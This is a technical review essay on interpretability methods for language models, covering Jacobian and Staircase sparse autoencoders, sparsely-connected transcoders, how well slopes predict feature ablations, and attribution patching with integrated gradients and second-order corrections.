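The paper's reported overall improvement of 8.54% seems to come from a unit error. Its summary table lists scores for layers 0 and 1 in tens of thousands and for layers 2 and 3 in hundreds of thousands. Adding the printed numbers without converting them to the same unit gives an improvement of exactly 8.54%. With the units converted, the total falls from about 348,000 to 345,000, an improvement of about 1%.

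This is partly because the benchmark also measures reconstruction. Even with every edge kept, the predictions differ from the original model's because the SAEs are imperfect, and this difference adds to the area. In an appendix, Fillingham and colleagues remove most of the effect by comparing each cut model with the uncut pair of SAEs. In this comparison, at the chosen values of λ, the Jacobian SAEs do 48% better than ordinary SAEs in layer 1 and 31% better in layer 2. They do about equally well in layer 0 and 74% worse in layer 3.

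Higher values of λ reduce this second score much further. In layer 2 it falls by 91% at the highest λ tested, but the main score at that setting is more than twice as bad as for ordinary SAEs. A poor dictionary can also easily get a low second score, because if its features carry little of the information the model needs, cutting their connections does little further harm.

The researchers had expected Jacobian SAEs to perform best in every layer, since their training targets connections directly. They suggest that the best λ may have fallen between the values they tried, or that the first and last layers are harder to make sparse. A mismatch between the training and the test may also contribute. The penalty favors few connections at each token, which can differ between tokens, while SCALAR ranks edges once for the whole dataset and removes the same ones for every token. A downstream feature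 that uses three inputs in one context and three others in the next therefore incurs a low penalty but counts as six edges in the benchmark.

### Reusing features from earlier layers

Some connections may exist only because each layer has its own dictionary. Much of what is in the residual stream passes through a layer unchanged. If one dictionary has a single feature for plural nouns and the next splits it into five, the map shows five connections even though the layer didn't change that information.

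Fillingham and colleagues address this with Staircase SAEs. The first SAE has n features, and each later one keeps all the earlier features and adds n more. All the SAEs share one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix, with each SAE using a larger slice than the one before, so an unchanged concept can keep the same feature from layer to layer. Each SAE has its own biases, which can turn off earlier features that aren't useful at that layer. The whole set uses only 1.5% more parameters than separate SAEs with n features each.

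Sharing leads to reuse, with 55% to 75% of the active features at a given layer coming from earlier slices. This reuse depends on letting later layers adjust the shared weights. When each layer trained only its own slice, later layers rarely used the earlier features, and the method did worse than ordinary SAEs.

The headline results are improvements in the relative score of about 60% across an MLP with its normalization and skip connection, and 63% across a whole transformer block. These totals have the same problem with units. The corrected figures are in brackets:

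| SAEs placed around | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with skip connection, toy model | 19% better (3% better) | 60% better (52% better) |
| Whole transformer block, toy model | 29% worse (64% worse) | 63% better (72% better) |
| MLP with skip connection, GPT-2 Small | 23% worse | 39% better |

Nearly all of the relative improvement comes from dividing by the number of possible edges. Around an MLP, a Staircase pair has twice as many possible edges as an ordinary pair, so it would score 50% better with the same curve. Across whole blocks, it has 2 to 20 times as many. On the absolute score, Staircase SAEs are about level with ordinary ones around the toy model's MLPs and clearly worse across its blocks, so these results don't show that a reader would have fewer edges to follow.

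The GPT-2 Small check covers only three layers and three prompts. The researchers describe testing at most a million of the roughly 600 million possible edges in an ordinary pair. If the curves stop at a million edges, the published areas under them imply an average KL divergence of 6 or more. The cut models' predictions would then have had little to do with the original model's, and the check would be comparing circuits that all reproduced the original model poorly.

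Reusing features didn't make them harder to understand. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 ordinary features and 1,000 Staircase features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, human judges preferred the ordinary feature 348 times and the Staircase feature 342 times, and had no preference 310 times.

### Why the penalty stops at the MLP

Fillingham and colleagues have no results for Jacobian SAEs across whole transformer blocks, and conclude that such SAEs can't be trained effectively there. Training them would take too much computation, because attention lets a feature at one token affect features at all later tokens. With 10 active features at each of 1,024 tokens, a single text has 10,240 upstream features and as many downstream ones, with about 50 million possible connections between them. Automatic differentiation would need a separate pass for each upstream feature. One could treat the other tokens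 as fixed, as Li does, but the penalty would then ignore everything that attention moves between tokens.

The penalty depends only on the total size of the Jacobian's entries, so it may be possible to estimate it with less compute. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026), a paper from a different part of machine learning, changes a few randomly chosen inputs at the same time and adds up the absolute changes in the outputs. If each output depends on few inputs, two of the changed inputs will rarely affect the same output, so their effects seldom cancel and the total is close to what changing them one at a time would give. The paper proves upper and lower bounds that link this estimate to the true sparsity. The method works best when the Jacobian is already sparse, which isn't the case at the start of SAE training. Nobody seems to have tried it on feature dictionaries.

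### Connections that are the same on every input

Another approach gives up derivatives and decides in advance which features may be connected. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a post about early-stage work, trains a replacement for all of a model's layers at once. It has a cross-layer transcoder for each MLP and an SAE for each attention layer's output. Between two features on the direct path through the residual stream, the fixed weight is eⱼ · dᵢ, as with ordinary transcoders. The new part is a mask M of zeros and ones:

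score of j = bⱼ + Σᵢ Mⱼᵢ (eⱼ · dᵢ) uᵢ

A zero in the mask removes the connection for every input. The full formula has extra factors for connections that pass through attention. It takes the attention patterns from the original model, so the mask does not simplify how those patterns are computed.

Training has to learn the mask along with the features. Each mask entry is 1 if an adjustable number is high enough and 0 otherwise. This step function has zero slope almost everywhere, so ordinary training can't adjust the number. The usual workaround, a straight-through estimator, computes the output with the step function but computes the update with the slope of a smooth function.

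The loss has four terms. The first is the reconstruction error with the mask applied, and the second is a penalty on the number of ones in the mask. The third is the reconstruction error when each dictionary takes the model's real activations as input, without a mask. This term gives a steadier training signal because, with the mask on, mistakes in early layers corrupt the inputs of later ones. The fourth keeps the masked version close to the unmasked one. Without it, the replacement might learn to produce the right outputs through different computations from the original model's.

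The approach differs from Jacobian SAEs in a few ways. Removed connections are exactly zero, so nobody has to pick a cutoff, and there is no long tail of weak effects that might add up to something large. The list of allowed inputs for a feature is also the same in every context, which is a stricter requirement than sparsity at each token. (There is one exception to the sparsity: every feature also receives a direct contribution from the model's initial token vectors, without any mask.)

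The only experiments are on Pythia-70M, with 4,096 features per dictionary, 16 of them active at a time, and 200 million training tokens. Reconstruction improved as the number of connections grew, but it remained much worse than with standard SAEs and transcoders, even with all connections allowed, because errors still build up from layer to layer. Many features also stopped activating during training. About as many did so in dictionaries trained the standard way, which suggests a problem in the basic setup, but even more were inactive with the mask on.

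Some of the connections look sensible. One feature responds to biographies, especially the parts about education, and features upstream of it respond to words such as "university" and "faculty". Other connections make less obvious sense, such as the strong input to a feature for tokens that follow a "y" from a feature for tokens after words like "digital" and "visual".

One feature, for capitalized words that follow "of", has 169 upstream connections, most of which seem to come from features for "of" in different contexts. A single "of" feature would have been enough, but the dictionary had split it into many. A per-token penalty would barely penalize this split, since only a few of the "of" features are likely to be active at the same token. The mask penalty includes all 169 connections, but training still didn't merge the "of" features.

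*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* cites an argument by Lucius Bushnaq that the difficulty may be more fundamental. A model may need both a broad direction such as "animal" and specific ones such as "elephant". If an SAE has features for both, it adds the "animal" component twice when it reconstructs the activation vector for an elephant, so the reconstruction loss discourages having both.

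The post's author expects a clear gain in interpretability only when features have fewer than about 20 connections, and doubts that the connections found so far reveal more than the largest fixed weights between standard SAEs would. The author leaves that comparison for later.

Memory is another obstacle, because a mask needs an entry for every pair of features. For two dictionaries of 4,096 features each, that is about 17 million entries. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, describes a transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B with about 98,000 features in each of 16 layers. A full mask for it would need nearly 10 billion entries for each pair of layers. A commenter on the post suggests computing weights only for features that are active or nearly active at a given token, much as Jacobian SAEs do.

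### Work since then

As of October 2026, there appears to be no direct successor that penalizes connections between features in a larger model, though newer methods use parts of the same approach. The training loss in *CLT-Forge* penalizes active features and features that never activate, but has no term for connections. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains transcoders that predict the next layer's state from a few features of the current one, and it too controls only the number of active features. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses a Jacobian to train SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, but this Jacobian has no entries for pairs of features. It is averaged over 1,000 prompts and relates directions in the model's activations at the SAE's layer to the model's final block.

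One can also simplify the model and leave the dictionaries as they are. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains GPT-2 to make its attention sparse, then draws attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. In ten graphs, accounting for 90% of the effect along an edge took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than in the original GPT-2. Each edge is therefore easier to explain, but these figures don't measure whether a feature has fewer edges. The graphs also describe the retrained model, which may compute its outputs differently from the original.

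## How well does the slope at one point describe what an MLP layer does to a feature?

As the ReLU example showed, a derivative near zero means only that small changes have little effect. Researchers usually care about larger changes, especially ablation. The slope predicts the result of an ablation only if it stays about the same between the feature's current activation and zero.

The curved part of an MLP in the Pythia models is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. Its slope is Φ(x) plus x times the height of the bell curve at x. At an input of 1 this comes to 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083. The table compares the slope's predictions with what a single neuron does:

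| Starting input | Slope | Step | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.083 | +0.2 | 0.217 | 0.221 |
| 1 | 1.083 | −2 | −2.17 | −1.00 |
| −0.75 | 0.0008 | +2 | 0.0015 | 1.29 |

The slope predicts the effect of the small step almost exactly. The step of −2 moves the neuron past its bend into the range where its output hardly varies, so the true change is less than half the predicted change. In the last row, the neuron starts at the bottom of GELU's shallow dip, where the slope is almost zero, but a large step still has a large effect.

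### Why many neurons may be straighter than one

A decoder direction generally shifts the inputs of many neurons, most of them only a little. Suppose 100 neurons all have an input of 1. One unit of the upstream feature raises each input by 0.1, and each neuron's output has a weight of 0.1 in the downstream score. The total slope is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1.083, which is again 1.083. But lowering the feature by 2 lowers each neuron's input only from 1 to 0.8, well short of the flat range. The score falls by 2.11, close to the 2.17 that the slope predicts.

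The remaining errors can also cancel. If the shift and the weight are both −0.1 instead of 0.1 for half of the neurons, the total slope is the same, but those neurons move up to 1.2 while the others move down to 0.8. The slopes get steeper in the first group and flatter in the second, and the score falls by 2.157, within half a percent of the prediction.

In general, let bₙ be the shift that one unit of the feature gives neuron n's input, and aₙ the weight of that neuron's output in the downstream score. For a change of t in the feature,

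change in score ≈ t Σ aₙ φ′(hₙ) bₙ + (t²/2) Σ aₙ φ″(hₙ) bₙ²

The sum with φ′ is the Jacobian entry, and the sum with φ″ is the leading error. In a strong connection, aₙ and bₙ mostly have the same sign, so the terms of the Jacobian entry add up. The error terms can still cancel, because squaring bₙ removes its sign. In a weak connection, the terms of both sums cancel. We might therefore expect the leading error to be smaller, relative to the Jacobian entry, in strong connections than in weak ones.

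This argument comes from the formula, and nobody appears to have tested it directly. It also doesn't apply to a feature that works mainly through one neuron. Such features may be common in transcoders, where Shabalin and Piotrowski call many features "neurons in disguise".

### Testing the slope on real activations

Farnik and colleagues tested how close to linear the relationships between upstream and downstream features are in their dictionaries. They took the upstream activations at a real token and randomly picked one active upstream feature and one active downstream feature. They then varied the upstream feature's activation while keeping the other upstream activations fixed, and recorded the downstream feature's activation, which gave one curve for each pair.

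The range ran from 0 to 5, or to 1 above the feature's actual activation if that was higher. Since the median activation was 2.5, most curves reached about twice the observed value as well as full ablation. The researchers sorted the curves into three classes:

- *Linear* curves are straight over the whole range.
- *JumpReLU-shaped* curves are zero on one side of some point, where they jump to a straight line.
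- *Other* curves fit neither description.

Of 10,000 curves, 88% were linear, 10% were JumpReLU-shaped and 2% were neither. Most curves in the last group had slopes that changed slowly. Farnik and colleagues repeated the classification for several layers of three Pythia models and for different dictionary sizes, penalties and numbers of active features, with a million samples each time. The share of linear curves was noticeably higher for Jacobian SAEs than for ordinary ones, but they show that comparison only in a chart.

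The jumps come from the TopK step at the end of the downstream encoder, which can switch a feature off abruptly. The MLP can't cause them, because GELU is smooth. The 88% figure may therefore understate how close to linear the MLP itself is.

The comparison with ordinary SAEs is harder to interpret, because the Jacobian penalty makes many curves flatter, and a flat line also counts as linear. If the classification allows a fixed amount of bending, more curves will pass as linear even if they bend just as much relative to their slopes.

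The researchers also subtracted 1 from the upstream activation and compared the size of the downstream change with that of the Jacobian entry. They report that the Jacobian predicted the change "nearly exactly" for 97.7% of 10 million pairs from layer 15 of Pythia-410M.

In a sample of 10,000 pairs from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, 97.5% matched the prediction, 2.1% had a derivative near zero but a large change in the downstream feature, and 0.4% missed the prediction in some other way. In the 2.1% group, the upstream activation was typically close to a jump, and subtracting 1 moved it across to the side where the downstream feature is off.

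### What the 97.7% figure supports

The paper gives no numerical tolerance for "nearly exactly", and this matters because most of the entries are tiny, averaging below 0.0007 for half of the feature pairs. If the slope predicts a change of 0.0007 and the true change is 0.0014, the prediction is off by a factor of two, but the error would be invisible on a plot that also has to show entries of 0.4. Predicting no change at all might also score well, and the paper doesn't report that baseline. (The typical entry among the 10 million pairs could be larger than 0.0007, because some feature pairs occur far more often than others.)

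Farnik and colleagues also found that the second derivative was effectively zero for the vast majority of curves. Small Jacobian entries weaken this evidence too, because a small slope can change by a large fraction while the second derivative stays close to zero. For example, a slope could double from 0.0007 to 0.0014 as the activation falls from 2.5 to zero, with a second derivative of only about 0.0003 in magnitude.

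The check is more informative about whether an entry can be near zero when the effect is large. This seldom happens, but large effects are also rare, so the failures could still be a sizable share of them. A token has 1,024 active pairs, and 2.1% of those is about 22. If subtracting 1 caused a large downstream change in 50 of the pairs, the Jacobian would miss about 22 of the 50, nearly half, while being right about 98% of all pairs.

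The paper doesn't report separate results for large entries, which are the ones someone tracing a circuit would follow. Its published examples suggest that subtracting 1 is a mild test for some of these large entries. In the pair of features that respond to words such as "didn", the largest entries are about 0.4, and the upstream activations in the same texts peak at 17 to 22, so subtracting 1 removes only about 5% of a peak activation.

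Full ablation would be a very different test for this pair. In one example text, the largest Jacobian entry is 0.399, the largest upstream activation is 19.4 and the largest downstream activation is 6.2. If these values come from the same token, the slope predicts that ablation would lower the downstream activation by 7.7, which is more than its full value of 6.2. The activation can't fall below zero, although the downstream score could keep following the straight line there. Under the same assumption, the predicted drop exceeds the downstream activation in all 12 published examples for this pair.

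Even at the median activation of 2.5, subtracting 1 removes only 40% of the activation. On a smoothly bending curve, the error grows roughly with the square of the step, so ablation, which subtracts the full 2.5, would give about 6 times the absolute error and 2.5 times the relative error of subtracting 1. A prediction that is 4% off after subtracting 1 would be about 10% off after ablation. The classification of curves is better evidence about ablation because it covers the whole range down to zero.

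Both checks change one feature at a time, so they can miss nonlinear interactions between features. For example, they would not detect that a downstream score is proportional to the product of two activations, because the score changes linearly with each activation when the other is fixed.

The results are good evidence that a near-zero Jacobian entry between two active features usually means a weak effect, at least in the MLPs of small Pythia models. They are much weaker evidence that the larger entries match the size of the actual effects.

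### Ablation across a whole block

Li measured relative errors, which makes small effects count as much as large ones. He scaled down each active upstream feature in turn, used the slope to predict the change in all the downstream scores, and reapplied the activation rule to the predicted scores. If the model were linear along the change, the predicted activations would be exact, so any error comes from curvature.

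The table gives the median error as a share of the true change, over all the active upstream features at 512 tokens:

| Dictionaries | Reduced by 10% | Halved | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, public TopK | 1.0% | 4.2% | 12.1% |
| Pythia-70M, Li's own TopK | 0.6% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Pythia-160M, public TopK | 0.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated), public ReLU | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

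All the Pythia-70M rows are for the block between layers 3 and 4. Ablation is twice as large a step as halving, and its relative error is two to three times as large. This roughly fits a bound that Li proves for each downstream score:

error ≤ ‖eⱼ‖ × L × ‖v‖² / 2

Here v is the change in the upstream activation vector, and L limits how fast the block's Jacobian can change over that step. The bound grows with the square of the step's size, so as a fraction of the true change, it grows roughly in proportion to the step's size.

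For most single ablations, then, the slope gives a good estimate of how the downstream scores change. But Li's function covers a whole transformer block, including the skip connection, which is exactly linear and can hide the slope's errors on the rest of the block. If 80% of a change passes straight through the skip connection and the slope is 25% off for the remaining 20%, the total error is only 5%. Farnik and colleagues' function has no skip connection, so their results test the MLP more directly.

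The low errors in the ReLU row may also be partly due to smaller ablations. Those dictionaries have about 87 active features per token, compared with 16 in the public TopK ones, so ablating one feature probably changes the model's state less.

### Gated MLPs

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Farnik and colleagues' test on a gated MLP. Gated MLPs may show more curvature, because a feature can change both factors of a gated neuron's output at once.

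In the earlier example of a gated neuron, g = 4, h = 3, and one unit of the feature adds 1 to g and 0.5 to h. The slope is about 5, so the predicted change in output when the feature falls by 2 is −10. With a GELU gate, the actual change is only −8.1, because g and h both fall to 2. For a standard GELU neuron whose input falls from 4 to 2, the output changes by −2.05, close to the predicted −2.00. So a gated neuron can respond nonlinearly even when it is strongly active, whereas a strongly active standard neuron is nearly linear. Spreading the feature over many neurons should make the prediction more accurate for both types, because each neuron's input shifts less.

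Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of Gemma's gated MLP with a transcoder doesn't test how far the input can move before either slope becomes inaccurate. The transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of fixed matrices, one for each active feature, so it stays constant until the set of active features changes, while the gated MLP's Jacobian can change continuously with the input. The two Jacobians could therefore agree at one input even if the MLP and the transcoder respond differently to an ablation.

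### Small changes across many layers

Over many layers, a model's response can be far from linear. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) changed the residual stream vector at layer 2 of six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and measured how far the stream moved at the second-to-last layer. They rotated the vector toward a chosen direction instead of adding to it, to keep its length fixed.

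Small rotations had little effect and larger ones had much more, a pattern called an activation plateau. On a plateau, the slope at the starting point underestimates the effect of a large change.

The size of the plateau depends on the direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built some directions from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and took others from the decoder of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. They then recorded the angle at which the response crossed a threshold, both for single directions and for mixtures of two. They modeled the response as depending on

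w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

where v₁ and v₂ are the parts of the change along the two directions, and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p is 2 and the sensitivities are equal, a mixture has the same effect as a single direction. If p is above 2, the model responds more to a change concentrated in one direction.

The exponent was about 2.3 for directions from matched prompts, between 2 and 2.3 for SAE directions, and about 2 for random directions. The difference between 2 and 2.3 is modest: at 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go only about 5% further to cross the threshold than it would at 2. The researchers see this difference as a sign that models suppress noise while letting real features through. In their Gemma example, random directions had weaker effects than feature directions at every angle, so a test that uses only random directions could make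 a model look flatter than it is along its features.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gives early evidence that the pattern comes from training. Its experiments moved the residual stream after the first layer gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output usually stayed almost constant, changed sharply at a single boundary, and then stayed almost constant again. Hundreds or thousands of MLP gates changed sign along the same path, so most of these sign changes made little difference to the output. Models with random weights had no such stable regions, and the boundaries between regions became sharper with more training and in larger models.

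The response to a change can plateau over many layers even if the curve for a single MLP is nearly straight. Earlier work found that plateaus become more pronounced as more layers separate the change from the measurement, and small errors in the slope can compound across those layers. If the slope at the starting point were 10% too low in each of 20 successive layers, the product of the slopes would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the true effect.

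## At which point should the derivative be taken?

The tests so far used the derivative at the model's original activations. An ablation moves a feature from its original value to zero, so we could also take the derivative at zero, at the middle of that move, or as an average over the whole move.

Suppose a downstream feature h depends on an upstream feature a like this:

h = ReLU(a − 1)

At a = 3, h is 2. Ablating a reduces h to 0, so the true effect has size 2. The edge is the activation, 3, times a slope, so its value depends on where the derivative is taken. The table also includes a smooth curve, h = a²/2, whose true effect is 4.5.

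| Linearization point | ReLU(a − 1) | a²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation, a = 3 | 3 | 9 |
| After the ablation, a = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midpoint, a = 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Average along the path from 3 to 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
| True effect | 2 | 4.5 |

The slope at 3 gives too large an effect because h stops changing once a falls below 1. The slope at 0 is zero, so it gives no effect at all. The slope at the midpoint is exact for any quadratic curve, but it fails for the ReLU because the bend isn't in the middle. Averaging the slope along the path gives the actual change in h. The slope is 1 for two thirds of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 2/3, and 3 × 2/3 = 2.

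One could also average the slope over many texts. If a is 3 at one token and 0.5 at another, the average slope of the ReLU function is 0.5, which predicts effects of 1.5 and 0.25. The true effects are 2 and 0. The average slope gives one number for each pair of features, which is useful for a general map, but its predictions can be wrong at every token. It is safer to compute the effect at each token and then average the effects, much as Fillingham and colleagues did when they ranked edges for SCALAR.

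### Why the path average is exact for a single feature

Let f(s) be the downstream score when the upstream feature has activation s and all the other upstream features keep their values. If the observed activation is u, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

f(u) − f(0) = ∫₀ᵘ f′(s) ds = u × ∫₀¹ f′(tu) dt

The last integral is the average slope of f between 0 and u. Multiplying the activation by this average therefore gives the true effect of the ablation, however curved f is. This method is called *integrated gradients*.

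The formula works for functions with bends but not for functions with jumps. If h is a JumpReLU feature with score a and threshold 1, ablating a from 3 to 0 lowers h by 3, but the path average gives a drop of only 2, because the slopes on either side of the jump don't include its height. Applying the method to the encoder scores and then selecting the active features again avoids the problem.

A computer has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. With ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 2.7, the estimate for ReLU(a − 1) is 1.8. With the midpoint of each step, from 0.15 to 2.85, it is 2.1. For a²/2, the same two rules give 4.05 and 4.5, and the second is exact. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints because, on smooth functions, doubling the number of steps cuts their error to about a quarter, compared with a half for endpoints. Both rules take the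 same amount of computation.

### What it leaves open when several features move

If several features change together, each one's contribution is the integral along the path of the partial derivative with respect to that feature. The contributions add up to the total change for any path, but how that change is divided among the features depends on the path.

For the earlier function c = 2·ReLU(a + b − 1), reducing both features from 1 to 0 lowers c by 2. If they shrink together in a straight line, the derivative of c with respect to each feature is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 after that, so each contributes 1. If one feature reaches zero before the other starts to shrink, it contributes 2 and the other contributes nothing, because c is already zero. The straight line is a sensible convention because it treats the features alike, but nothing in the model makes it more correct than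 the other paths.

A joint path also measures something different from ablating one feature at a time. Compare the AND-like function above with an OR-like one, min(a + b, 1), again at a = b = 1:

| | 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) | min(a + b, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge from each feature, using the original slope | 2 | 0 |
| True effect of ablating one feature | 2 | 0 |
| Each feature's share along the straight joint path | 1 | 0.5 |
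| True effect of ablating both | 2 | 1 |

In the first column, the plain slope gives the effect of a single ablation exactly, while the joint path gives half of it. In the second, the slope is zero at the original activations because a + b is well above 1. Ablating one feature also has no effect, because the other is enough on its own. Only the joint path gives a nonzero value, which shows that the two features matter together.

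Apollo Research's *Interpretability* argues for using integrated gradients to measure how strongly pairs of features in adjacent layers interact, because simpler measures fail on common counterexamples. The zero slope in the OR case is one such counterexample. But the effect of removing one particular feature is best measured by varying only that feature.

### Attribution patching

The practice of using slopes to predict the effects of interventions inside language models grew out of activation patching. In that technique, a researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies a single activation from one run into the other, and sees how the output changes. Ablation is the special case in which the new value is zero. Each patch requires its own run of the model.

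Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the patches at once:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) · gradient at the old activation

Attribution patching takes the derivative at the model's state before the patch. For an ablation, its formula reduces to minus the edge. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

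Nanda compared the estimates with exact patches in GPT-2 Small, on sentences in which John and Mary go to a store, John gives the bag to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and for most layer outputs, but bad for the first MLP layer and for whole residual stream vectors. According to Nanda, the residual stream estimates were bad because LayerNorm rescales each vector, so a patch's size matters only relative to the rest of the stream, and replacing the whole vector is never a small change. The first MLP layer seems to act as an extension of the table of token vectors, and moving from one token's entry to another's is more like a switch than a gradual change.

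In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the same estimate to edges between components. Removing the edges with the smallest estimates recovered known circuits better than the slower existing methods, which used exact patches.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied when the plain slope misses important components, using Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. One of the two main causes they found is saturation, as in the OR example. An attention weight already close to 1 barely responds to a small change, though a large change could bring it to zero. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using slopes only for the rest of the model, removed most of these misses.

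The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.05. If the slope overestimates the indirect part by just 5%, that part becomes 0.9975 and the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. To find such components, Kramár and colleagues run the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. The two parts then don't cancel in every pass, but the average is a score for ranking components, no longer an estimate of the effect.

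The tests by Kramár and colleagues were also about ranking. They counted the model runs needed to find the components with the largest true effects when components are checked in the estimated order. The plain slope already beat every alternative that didn't build on it. Kramár and colleagues state that they have no evidence on how closely the estimated sizes match the true ones.

### Integrated gradients on SAE features

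In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied these estimates to SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, and estimated how much each feature affects, for example, the model's preference for "is" over "are". They kept an extra component containing the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that the model's behavior stayed the same.

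Marks and colleagues checked two estimates, the plain slope and integrated gradients with ten steps, against exact patches on 30 sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. The plain slope was accurate for most features, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where Nanda had also found problems with much larger components. Integrated gradients were significantly more accurate there, and they used them for the rest of the paper. Their scatter plots of estimated against exact effects show where the plain slope fails, but it is hard to work out an expected error for a given feature from them.

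Two details limit what this result says about edges. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients only for the effect of a feature on the model's output. For an edge from feature i to feature j, they multiplied three quantities:

(slope of the output with respect to j) × Wⱼᵢ × (change in i)

They compute both slopes at the original activations, so the feature-to-feature Jacobian in their circuits is the ordinary one, even for the first MLP layer. For two features in successive residual streams, they also subtract the part of the effect that passes through the attention and MLP features in between.

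The other detail is that Marks and colleagues must move all the features in a layer along the path together. They write that the amount of computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model, but not with the number of features in a layer, which would be impossible if each feature moved separately. Each feature therefore gets a share of the joint change, which can differ from its own effect by a factor of two, as with the AND-like function. Their check against exact patches suggests that this caused little error in Pythia-70M, at least on that one kind of sentence.

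### Averaging between two prompts

EAP-IG, a variant that takes less compute, has become common for scoring edges. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) applies Nanda's estimate to edges, and IG stands for integrated gradients. The variant is meant to address saturation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that where the slope at the original activation is close to zero, the plain score is small "regardless of how much the activation itself matters". According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), EAP-IG averages the slope along a straight line between the two prompts' input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. Every component in the model can share the same few runs.

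EAP-IG's saving can make its estimates less accurate. It multiplies the average slope by the total change in an internal activation, but that activation may not change at an even rate as the embeddings do. Suppose a feature's activation is a = 3t² when the embeddings are a fraction t of the way along the path. Then a is above 1, and ReLU(a − 1) has a slope of 1, only for the last 42% of the path. The estimate is 3 × 0.42, or about 1.3, although the true effect is 2. Using more steps would not remove this error, because it comes from the activation's uneven change along the path. All the other activations also change, so the slopes may be measured under conditions that never arise when only one feature changes.

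### Corrections from 2026

Instead of averaging slopes, one can estimate how fast the slope is changing. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term of the Taylor series:

effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, all for a single component. Software can compute Hδ with one extra backward pass, without storing H. For large changes, δ is split into several steps and the formula is applied at each.

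They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. Some of the results for attention heads are in the table, where "names" is the John and Mary task:

| Model and task | Plain slope | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
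| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |

The five-step correction and integrated gradients are about equally accurate, and both leave large errors in the third and fourth rows. This is odd because integrated gradients for a single component should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. On Pythia-410M, the error stayed at about 18% when the number of steps increased from 10 to 35, so too few steps can't be the main problem there, and the cause isn't clear.

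Zhang and Wang also compared each neuron's own curvature with the curvature of the output as a function of that neuron. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Most of the error therefore arises in the layers after the component. An edge between neighboring layers ends before most of those layers, which may partly explain why Li's errors for a single block were only 2% to 12%.

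The second-order formula can't improve the estimate for ReLU(a − 1) at a = 3, because the second derivative there is zero, as in the AND example. The same problem would arise for downstream features with piecewise linear encoders. Zhang and Wang list scaling up to SAE features as a next step.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses the fact that most of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. The method measures a small representative sample of components exactly, then adds the sample's median error to the estimates for all unmeasured components. The remaining exact measurements go to the components with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time measuring only the components with the largest estimates.

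Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. On a factual completion task, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. Because this method requires no assumptions about the shape of the curve, it could in principle work for features whose encoders have bends and jumps.

Other methods change how the gradient passes backward through the model. Zhang and colleagues mention relevance patching, which replaces gradients with different propagation coefficients, and GIM, which adjusts how gradients pass through softmax and normalization. In Zhang and Wang's tests, GIM was less accurate than the plain slope on 12 of 13 tasks. But GIM is meant to find sets of edges that reproduce the model's behavior, and a method can do that well without accurately estimating the effects of single heads.

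### Costs, and when the plain slope is enough

The table gives the number of passes needed to estimate how n upstream features in one layer affect a single downstream quantity, with S steps for the path methods:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | With n = 32, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain slope | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients, all features together | S | S | 10 and 10 |
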